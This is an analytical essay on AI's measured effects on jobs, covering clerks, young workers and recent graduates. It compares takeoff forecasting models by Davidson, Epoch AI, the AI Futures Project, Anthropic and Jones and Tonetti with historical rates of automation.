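The economists suggest that AI is harder to adopt for some tasks than others, for example when the work involves confidential records that managers don't want in a chatbot. Medical secretaries and bank tellers work almost entirely with such records. Clerks may also have less freedom than managers to choose their tools. If these barriers are limiting clerks' use of AI, it should rise as employers buy systems that can handle private records.

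Two other explanations for clerks' low rate of AI use are less reassuring. If software answers the telephone instead of a receptionist, the survey would record her as a worker without AI, and if she lost her job it would not record her as a receptionist at all. AI could also move scheduling, filing and form-filling from clerks to other workers, as typing moved from typists to managers. In the Census Bureau's household survey, 27% of all workers had used AI for administrative tasks, far more than the share of workers who are clerks.

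### The mix of jobs since ChatGPT

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, made the most direct comparison with earlier office technology. It measured how fast the mix of occupations had changed since ChatGPT's release and compared this with the pace of change when computers, and then the internet, spread through workplaces. The churn measure of Deming and his colleagues uses the same idea.

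beSpacific's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) reproduces the main findings of October 2025. The mix was changing faster than in the past, but not by much, and the faster change had begun before AI was widespread. The researchers also found no sign that employment or unemployment had moved differently in the jobs most exposed to AI. A year later the answer was the same. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the Lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 found no clear link between AI use and employment.

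These results rule out the sudden collapse that some people expected, but they don't show much more. The same test a few years into the PC era would have found nothing dramatic either, since the number of American secretaries kept rising until about 1995. An occupational mix that changes at about the same pace as in the computer era is consistent with both continuity and a break that has not started yet.

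Employers' own accounts are similar. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine per cent of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4%, less than half a point a year, and cut employment by 0.7%. Their employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

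In the Census Bureau's supplement, 95.7% of answers reported no change in employment because of AI, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease. The figures from two years earlier were almost identical.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, however, reports regressions in which job cuts were significantly associated with integrating AI across departments and spending money to change operations. Workers' use of AI for their own tasks had no significant association with job cuts once these other kinds of adoption were taken into account. AT&T similarly had to change much else along with its switches. If the pattern holds, few firms have cut jobs because few have reorganised, and the number could grow as more do. But only about 2% of firms reported cuts, and a company that had already decided to shrink might also be keener to invest in AI.

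### Denmark

The best-known study of AI's effect on wages comes from Denmark. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied the adoption of AI tools by 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 2023 and 2024. They found no significant effect on pay or hours, according to a summary in Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's blog.

This is a harder test than asking executives for their impressions, because it checks for effects on the people who adopted the tools. But it covers the years of the early chatbots, before AI could carry out long tasks on its own. Wages and hours also give little information about people whom firms decided not to hire, and most of the evidence for an effect has since been found among them.

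### Young workers

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors used monthly payroll records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. In the November 2025 version of their paper, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other jobs, while employment of more experienced workers held steady. The fall was concentrated in jobs where AI tends to automate work rather than augment it. Employers had reduced the number of people they employed but hardly changed pay.

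A relative fall of 16% does not mean 16% fewer jobs. If a firm's young staff went from 100 to 90 in exposed jobs and from 100 to 107 in other jobs, the relative fall would be 16%, because 90 is 16% less than 107. When the paper was revised in August 2026, Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reported a smaller absolute fall of about 11% in employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths of occupations between November 2022 and June 2026.

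Late 2022 is an awkward starting point because interest rates were rising and technology companies, which had hired heavily, were about to cut back. Young programmers might have struggled even without AI. The economists tried to account for this by comparing jobs within the same firm, which removes the effect of anything that hit a whole company. Their result also held when they left out technology firms and jobs that people can do from home. But their method can't remove the effect of a slump in one occupation across all employers. An economist writing in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* judged the evidence on AI's current effects inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature. The Stanford group has responded by publishing its key results every month, with the stated aim of making the effects measurable.

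Later evidence from other sources is mixed. In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland in November, Kaymak (2026) found that unemployment since late 2022 had risen more in occupations more exposed to AI, especially among young workers. People in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs but were not losing jobs any faster.

Slower hiring can raise unemployment without extra layoffs. If 1% of an occupation's workers lose their jobs each month and take three months to find another, about 3% are out of work at any time. If the search takes four months, about 4% are. Human resources executives see AI's effects mostly in merged roles and in vacancies that firms choose not to fill, according to SIEPR (2026), a Stanford economics institute.

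Kaymak's result conflicts with other findings on the same labour market. McCrory found no faster rise in unemployment in jobs exposed to AI, though he found slower hiring of young people. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reports that the length of unemployment in exposed jobs had stayed stable, which is nearly the opposite of what Kaymak found. The differences probably come from how each study defines exposure and which months it covers. These choices can determine whether a study detects an effect this small.

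Two studies of new graduates, both from September 2026, also seem to disagree. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that graduates with the majors most exposed to AI were initially 5 percentage points less likely to have a job and earned 13% less, partly because they had gone into lower-paying industries. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at June, July and August 2026, the first summer when they thought AI was common enough at work for its effects to show. They found no jump in unemployment among recent graduates compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking raised the unemployment rate by nearly two points but did not change the result.

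Both findings could be right. Fairlie and Wu's comparison covers all recent graduates. If one graduate in five had an exposed major and the employment rate in that group fell by 5 percentage points, the rate for all graduates would fall by only one point, which a household survey could easily miss. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a shop counts as employed, so she would not raise Fairlie and Wu's unemployment rate, but she would lower earnings in the Census Bureau's data.

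After a city switched to dial telephones, operators who had lost their jobs were still worse off ten years later, but young women starting work soon found other jobs. With AI, experienced workers have so far kept their jobs, while recent graduates and other newcomers are having trouble getting hired. One reason for the difference may be how quickly employers make the change. AT&T replaced nearly all its local operators in a city overnight, whereas a company that adopts AI gradually can shrink by leaving entry-level posts empty.

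Young women in the 1920s could move into typing and restaurant work. If the graduates of 2023 to 2026 catch up within a few years, their trouble will look like an ordinary adjustment, which would support continuity. If they don't, and later classes fare worse, that would be the first solid evidence for Amodei's claim that AI also affects the jobs people would otherwise move into. For now, the findings on young workers are the strongest evidence for a break, but they concern a small part of the workforce and economists still dispute them.

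### Customer service, secretaries and office clerks

Office and administrative support was shrinking before generative AI existed. Its share of US employment fell 22% in the decade to 2022, or about 2.5% a year, so evidence that AI has changed the trend would have to show a faster fall. The Labor Department does not expect one. It projects nearly 180,000 fewer office clerks by 2034, a fall of 7%, and more than 150,000 fewer customer service representatives, a fall of 5.5%, according to NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?*. Total employment would have to grow by nearly a fifth for a 7% fall in the number of office clerks to match the earlier 22% fall in share.

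The projected decline in customer service jobs would still reverse a trend, since the number of representatives grew by 32% between 2008 and 2018. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors also list the job as highly exposed to AI. But only three in ten representatives use AI, about half the predicted rate, and most companies that have adopted it have not changed how they work. The low rate of use fits slow diffusion, but it would be the same if companies were leaving representatives' tools unchanged and sending more calls straight to software.

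The Department's analysts in the 1980s failed to foresee the fall in the number of typists, which gives some reason to doubt that the number of clerks will decline so slowly. But they also expected office equipment to slow clerical growth far more than it did.

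## What takeoff models assume about past automation

The Labor Department's analysts forecast how many clerks there will be in 2034 largely from how industries have staffed their offices in the past. People who model AI takeoff mostly start from the computing power used to train AI or from AI's test scores, and past rates of automation play little or no part in their models. This greatly changes the answer. At the rate that Jones and Tonetti estimated from a chatbot's answers, 1.7% of people's remaining tasks a year, machines would need centuries to take over nearly everything people now do. Davidson gives a takeoff of less than three years a probability of about 50%.

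### Forecasts built on computing power

Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy relies on effective compute, the amount of calculation used to train the largest AI system, adjusted for the quality of the software. A training method that gets the same result from half the calculation doubles effective compute. Davidson guesses that AI able to do every cognitive task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, and he considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

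He then estimates the growth rate of effective compute by adding the growth rates of software quality, computing power per dollar and spending on the largest training run. In his simplest version, effective compute roughly triples each year, so a 10,000-fold increase takes about eight years. His full model adds AI's own contribution to research and investment, and his best guess there is five years. When he ran that model 10,000 times with varied settings, the median was about three years, partly because some runs made AI research easier to automate than other work. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the model's documentation, gives a median of 3.6 years.

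Davidson's own estimate also allows for delays and sudden jumps that the model leaves out. His median is still three years, but he gives a one-in-five chance that takeoff takes less than ten months and the same chance that it takes more than ten years.

He does use history, but mostly the history of research. He estimates from past data that each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research led to roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. To guess how fast investment could rise, he looked at wartime munitions production and at American defence and space research after the Second World War. He based his 10,000-fold gap on comparisons between successive language models and on how intelligence varies with brain size. None of this evidence concerns how fast offices or factories handed tasks to machines. The closest he comes is an argument he lists for a slow takeoff, that computers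 took decades to pass through the human range at chess, draughts and Go. He suggests that investment was lower then and that AI wasn't yet speeding up its own development.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model, uses Davidson's idea of a gap in computing power. It takes one number about automation from history, the share of labour tasks that machines could already do at the start of 2025, which Epoch AI sets at 10% based on two sources. Spending on computing rose from nothing to about 0.1% of world output by the 2000s, which in GATE's equations implies that computers did about a tenth of tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo also found a net change of about 10% in the task content of American production between 1987 and 2017.

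That second figure is an odd choice for a starting level, because it measures thirty years of change and leaves out everything before 1987. As an annual rate, it would be only about 0.35% after subtracting new tasks, but GATE doesn't use it as a rate. With the default settings, the automated share stays at 10% until effective compute is tens of thousands of times that of the largest training run of early 2025. After that, each tenfold increase adds about 15 percentage points, until machines can do everything.

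In GATE, the kind of automation that has gone on since 1950 stops until AI is powerful enough to resume it. Epoch AI also leaves out all technological progress outside AI, and acknowledges that this may make its growth estimates too cautious. It treats AI as a new kind of thing on the grounds that AI, unlike earlier machines, may eventually do every task that people do.

The AI Futures Model, published by the AI Futures Project in December 2025, extends a trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can finish in tests, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The group estimates when AI will automate coding at an AI company, then when it will match the best researchers' judgement about which experiments to run, and finally how fast AI will improve once it does all the research itself. The trend is based on only a few years of software tests. The group calls its translation from AI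 research to other work very rough, and the model does not include clerical jobs.

### Which tasks count

Davidson weights tasks by their economic value in 2020 and uses people's pay to estimate what 20% of them is worth. World output is about $100 trillion a year and workers receive about half of it, so AI that did a fifth of their work would be worth about $10 trillion a year. A task therefore counts only if people were still paid to do it in 2020. People had stopped being paid to connect local calls decades earlier, so a century of clerical automation appears to have no weight in his percentages. His full model supports this reading, because it reserves a fixed share of tasks for ordinary machines, and neither people nor AI can take those over.

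*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Anthropic's three scenarios, counts only tasks that people did in 2024 and weights each by its share of pay. It lists further improvement in machines at tasks automated before then among the things its model leaves out. Only Jones and Tonetti count all past automation, and they put the automated share of American private business at 81% in 2023.

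| Model | Tasks it counts | Work machines already did | What it takes from history | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Cognitive tasks, by 2020 value | No weight | Returns to research on chips and software | 0.67 |
| GATE | Labour tasks, counted equally | 10% | The starting share | 0.61 |
| AI Futures Model | Research at AI companies | Not counted | Trend in the length of coding tasks | not used in this form |
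| Anthropic's scenarios | Tasks people did in 2024, by pay | No weight | 2% growth without AI; new tasks, in one scenario | 0.5 |
| Jones and Tonetti | A fixed list since 1950, counted equally | 81% | The automation rate and machines' rate of improvement | 0.3 |

Two people could therefore agree about the state of the economy and still report very different shares of automated tasks. If machines took over a fifth of the 19% of tasks that Jones and Tonetti leave to people, the automated share on their list would rise from 81% to about 85%. Davidson would count the same change as a rise from 0% to 20%. The conversion is rough because he covers only cognitive tasks and weights them by value.

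A list like Davidson's can leave out earlier automation because the automation rate is also a fraction of the tasks people still do. A rate of 1.7% a year therefore applies to the list directly. But a list fixed in 2020 can't include work that people start doing afterwards, a problem Davidson acknowledges. Epoch AI notes that some writers, citing history, expect new tasks to prevent full automation, and says it left new tasks out to keep the model simple.

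Korinek and colleagues do allow for new tasks. In their modest scenario, one new task for people appears for every two that AI automates, a ratio they take from Acemoglu and Restrepo's study of the American economy. The ratio is one for every four in the substantial scenario, and no new tasks appear in the extreme scenario. Only the modest scenario therefore uses a historical rate of reinstatement. The extreme scenario assumes that reinstatement fails, which is Amodei's central claim, so its results can't be evidence for that claim.

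### How much the remaining tasks hold output back

The last column of the table matters as much as the list of tasks. Suppose AI takes over half of all tasks, workers move to the other half, and AI's output on its half becomes unlimited. Leaving other machinery aside, Davidson's formula says that total output rises by a factor of:

(1 / (1 − 0.5))^(1 / (1 − σ))

Output becomes 8 times as large at his σ of 0.67, 4 times as large at Anthropic's 0.5, and about 2.7 times as large at the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use.

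The estimates differ more for larger changes. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI doing all cognitive work, with no extra machinery, would raise world output about sixfold. Jones and Tonetti calculate that infinite productivity in cognitive work would raise output by less than a fifth. They value cognitive work at a third of output and keep all other workers in their current jobs, while Davidson treats nearly all human work as having a cognitive part that AI could do. Jones and Tonetti's calculation also leaves out anything that a secretary who lost her job to AI would produce elsewhere, so it gives a lower estimate than their full model would.

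The other values are assumptions, like Jones and Tonetti's 0.3. Anthropic's value traces back to a study of three broad groups of occupations, and Davidson calls his own evidence only weakly relevant. People can therefore disagree about takeoff because they assume different values for a parameter that neither side has observed.

### From 20% to 99%

Suppose that machines have taken over 20% of the tasks people do today and that the old rate continues. How long until they have taken over 99%? The share left to people has to fall from 80% to 1%, so:

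years = ln(0.80 / 0.01) / 0.017 = 4.38 / 0.017 ≈ 258

Automating the first 20% of tasks would have taken about 13 years. At the computer industry's rate of 4.2% of remaining tasks a year, going from 20% to 99% would take about a century. Doing it in three years would require machines to take over about 77% of the remaining tasks every year. A constant rate also never reaches 100%, because some tasks are always left, so extending the old trend never leads to Davidson's endpoint.

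A three-year takeoff looks absurd in this comparison partly because the two figures measure different things. The 1.7% measures what machines have automated, after all the delays in buying, installing and reorganising. Davidson measures what AI could automate within about a year of firms trying, if they had enough computing power to replace everyone doing the task.

The telephone exchange shows how much the length of a takeoff can depend on whether it is measured by what machines could do or by what they did. Measured by what the machines could do in large cities, the takeoff would have lasted a few years around 1917, while measured by what they did across the country, it would have lasted about sixty. Small towns account for part of the gap, since automatic equipment wasn't worth its cost there until later, and Davidson's sense of "could" requires that the change be profitable.

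Davidson expects AI's impact to lag its abilities in much the same way, with two exceptions. He thinks delays will be short in AI research and chipmaking, which face fewer regulations and no wary customers. He also thinks AI well above human ability might remove the delays itself. Software that could redesign bills and directories would have helped AT&T, though it would not have sped up regulators' approval of the prices.

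It is also hard to tell when takeoff starts, because, as Davidson admits, the share of tasks AI could do will be hard to measure in practice. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected 14% of the economy's tasks, weighted by pay. All of these tasks are in cognitive occupations, which hold 62% of jobs, so AI affected roughly 22% of the work there. That is just past Davidson's threshold for the start of takeoff, but the estimate counts tasks on which people use AI for help as well as tasks that AI takes over, so it does not show that takeoff has begun.

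### Anthropic's scenarios as automation rates

Korinek and colleagues are unusual in distinguishing the tasks AI could automate from those it has automated. They multiply the share of tasks that AI affects by how often people use it for those tasks, and then by the fraction of that use in which AI does the task outright instead of helping a worker. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from their inputs, and the final one gives the automation rate between mid-2026 and the start of 2030.

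| Scenario for 2030 | Tasks AI affects | How often AI is used on them | Use that automates | Tasks automated | Automation rate a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% | 20% | 50% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 75% | 9% | 2.4% |
| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 90% | 27% | 8.6% |

These rates cover AI alone. Korinek and colleagues assume that the economy would grow by 2% a year without it, and that trend includes any automation still coming from older machines. If the historical rate of 1.7% a year continued alongside AI, the modest scenario would raise that rate by about a quarter. The substantial scenario would bring the total to about 4.1% a year, almost exactly the computer industry's rate, and the extreme one would bring it to about 10%, roughly six times the historical rate.

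This puts Anthropic's scenarios on the same scale as the historical record, which the headline growth figures do not. It also allows a rough check against workers' reported time savings, which imply a rate of about 0.6% a year, closest to the modest scenario. That match is little evidence for or against the other two scenarios, because the three diverge almost entirely after 2027.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, but they asked 10,980 American adults when AI would manage various tasks, how widely people would use it and how long displaced workers would take to find new jobs. With the median answers as inputs, the model gave a result close to the substantial scenario, with output about 8% higher in 2030 than it would be without AI. The public thus seems to expect automation to be much faster than it has been historically, though few respondents can have thought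 of it in those terms.

### Two futures from one model

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, part of each year's output pays for research. Research produces ideas, and ideas improve machines much faster than they improve people. Firms hand a task to a machine when that becomes cheaper than paying a worker, so better machines take over more tasks. This raises output, which pays for more research, in a cycle Jones and Tonetti call a flywheel.

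The model has two runs, which differ in how fast machines improve relative to people. The "continuation" run uses the historical rate for private business, where machines improved at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. The "break" run assumes the whole economy matches the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points.

In the continuation run, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant 2% growth. In the break run, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The equations no longer describe anything real at that point, but the path to it is still informative because it shows that the explosion takes about 35 years even with every machine improving as computers have.

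The break run simulates what would happen if the whole economy behaved like computer manufacturing, and it assumes that the economy already does so at the start. Growth in the first year is 4.2%, more than double the long-run American rate, before AI has done anything new. This starting rate also shows how far the run is from a forecast.

Jones and Tonetti explain the difference between the runs with a measure of increasing returns, written Φ. It works out as the percentage by which output per person eventually rises when spending on research rises by 1%:

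Φ = ⅓ × (0.5 + 0.57 × θ)

Raising research spending by 1% eventually increases the stock of ideas by a third of a percent. Each 1% increase in ideas makes people 0.5% better at their tasks and machines θ% better. The eventual percentage gain in output, Φ, is therefore (0.5 + 0.57θ)/3, where 0.57 reflects machines' share of income relative to workers', including the effect of reinvesting the extra output in more machines. Matching the private business record requires a θ of 4.13, which gives a Φ of 0.95. Matching the computer industry requires a θ of 9.96, which gives a Φ of 2.06.

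When Φ is below 1, each round of feedback is smaller than the last. At a Φ of 0.95, a 1% rise in research spending adds 0.95% to output, which raises research spending by 0.95% and adds another 0.90% to output, and the total is finite. At 2.06, each round adds about twice as much as the one before, and growth has no ceiling. With population growing at 1% a year, growth in the continuation run approaches 19% a year in the very long run, but so slowly that a person born today would see little of the increase.

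The number 0.95 is uncomfortably close to 1. Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula that links Φ to the automation rate (x, in per cent):

Φ ≈ (0.5 + x / (1 − σ)) / 3

The table applies it to values of x and σ consistent with the measurements, with everything else unchanged. If the chatbot's figure for 2023 was off by five percentage points in either direction, the automation rate could be from 1.4% to 2.1%.

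| Automation rate | σ | Φ | Eventual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85% (half the estimate) | 0.3 | 0.57 | Steady |
| 1.4% | 0.3 | 0.83 | Steady |
| 1.7% | 0.3 | 0.98 | Steady, just |
| 2.1% | 0.3 | 1.17 | Explosive |
| 1.7% | 0.2 | 0.88 | Steady |
| 1.7% | 0.5 | 1.30 | Explosive |

A plausible error in either number is enough to change the long-run outcome from stable to explosive growth, and the historical record isn't precise enough to show which one the old trend leads to. This uncertainty matters less over the next few decades. Jones and Tonetti simulated a continuation of the old trend twice, once with 3% of tasks permanently impossible to automate and once with machines eventually able to do everything, and the two paths were indistinguishable for 75 years. Their finding that growth stays near 2% until 2075 is therefore much more robust than their findings about the centuries after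 it.

### McCluskey's objection

The blogger Peter McCluskey heard Jones present the paper in 2026 and objected to its timing. In the version he discusses, the fastest scenario has growth of 13% a year by 2040, while he expects at least 30%. He accepts the equations and thinks the same model would produce his forecast if it used his assumptions.

He argues that σ matters only as long as the weak links are tasks done by slowly improving people. Once general-purpose robots can do those tasks, the limits will be inputs such as energy, whose supply machines can expand. Industry will be able to grow without the tasks robots still can't do, perhaps nursing a patient with dementia or playing professional sport. He expects such general-purpose robots by about 2030 and thinks software is no longer the main obstacle.

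Jones and Tonetti don't reply to him in their paper, but it suggests what they would say. They already include a future in which machines take over every task, and growth does explode in it. They differ from him on when machines will take over the last tasks, and they base their answer on the past, in which the tasks machines have yet to take over go slowly. They could also point out that his forecast has little room for error. If machines became infinitely productive at 95% of tasks and people still had to do the other 5%, output at σ = 0.3 would rise to about 3.6 times its previous level, and growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve.

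McCluskey could answer that building more factories doesn't require the last 5%. That may be true, but output in Jones and Tonetti's model includes everything people pay for, and people tend to spend more on what machines can't provide as they get richer. Their reply is weaker on the hardest tasks, because no economy has reached them and the shape of the curve there is an assumption. The disagreement is a factual one about robots, and it should be clear by the early 2030s who was closer.

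### AI in AI research

The models also treat research differently. Jones and Tonetti use the same automation process for research as for everything else, so scientists' work is automated exactly as fast as truck driving and hairdressing, and AI cannot automate research first. Korinek and colleagues tie research spending to the size of the economy and assume that discoveries do not speed up automation. Even in their extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% larger than it would be without AI. Any effect of AI improving itself has to be included in the gains per task that they assume at the outset. They say the effects they find are probably a lower bound.

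Davidson and the AI Futures Project assume that AI research is among the easiest work to automate. In Davidson's model, takeoff takes less than half as long when AI helps with its own development, so much of the disagreement about takeoff depends on whether AI speeds up AI research.

The direct evidence is strongest for coding, which engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic say they have almost entirely automated. Research also requires deciding which experiments are worth running, and those experiments compete for a limited supply of chips. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project thought that AI was probably already speeding up research, but that the size of the effect was unclear.

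Under AI Futures Project's demanding test, coding is fully automated when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, had moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the group's forecasts slightly again. But the group's December 2025 model had put the date three to five years later than its previous model did, mainly because the forecasters changed how they represented AI's help with research. Revisions this large show that the evidence does not yet narrow the date much.

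*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note from METR, whose coding tests the AI Futures Project relies on, makes a related criticism. The AI Futures Model has 33 settings. One controls whether each doubling in the length of tasks AI can finish comes more easily than the last, and changing it alone could move the predicted date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. The note's own model has eight settings and predicts 99% automation of AI research in about 2032.

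Automating AI research by 2032 would be consistent with a century of slow automation everywhere else, because AI research is a small, digital industry with no customers to reassure and no paper files to convert. Past industries have also automated at very different rates, with computer manufacturing and retailing far apart. The break with the past would come if automated research then improved the machines in every other industry. Jones and Tonetti's simulations can't test this because they don't let research automate faster than the rest of the economy.

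### Three uses for the old rate

The historical record can serve as a default, to be abandoned only when the evidence requires it. The data on AI use support this default so far, since the time saved doesn't look like a jump. But anyone relying on it would be slow to notice a break, because even a jump to the computer industry's rate would take years to distinguish from measurement error.

The past rate of automation could also serve as a minimum. Older machines will presumably keep taking over tasks while AI takes over others, and adding the old rate back to the Anthropic scenarios on this assumption gives 2.1% to 10% a year. The same addition is a reasonable way to repair GATE, in which ordinary automation stops. But ordinary automation could slow, because firms that spend heavily on AI may spend less on other machines. Some of the tasks AI automates would have gone to ordinary software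 anyway, so adding the two rates counts them twice.

A forecaster can also leave the old rate out, as Davidson, Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project do. This is reasonable for predicting what AI could do, because the old rate mixes ability with installation, but it is harder to justify for predicting effects on the economy. Chips have improved enormously since the 1970s while the estimated automation rate in private business barely moved, so growth in computing power alone has been a poor guide to how many tasks machines take over. AI, unlike those earlier computers, learns more from more computing power, which is a plausible reason to expect a tighter link between computing power and automation in future. But it doesn't show how strong that link will be, and Davidson's range of 10 to 100 million for his central number reflects this uncertainty.

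The table shows what each choice implies for the work people do now, if the rate held for ten years.

| Use of the old rate | Automation rate a year | Today's tasks that people would still do after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 1.7% | 84% |
| Floor, plus Anthropic's substantial scenario | 4.1% | 66% |
| Floor, plus Anthropic's extreme scenario | 10.3% | 36% |
| Left out: Davidson's median takeoff, with no delay in adoption | 77% | almost none |

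The last row is an upper limit, since Davidson expects delays. Leontief and Duchin's forecast for clerks, which also started from what machines could do, was about twenty years early. A delay of that length would stretch Davidson's three-year median to roughly two decades, much of an office worker's career. We can't tell from computing power whether AI will shorten the delay as well as the takeoff, and the historical rate covers only machines that needed people to install them.
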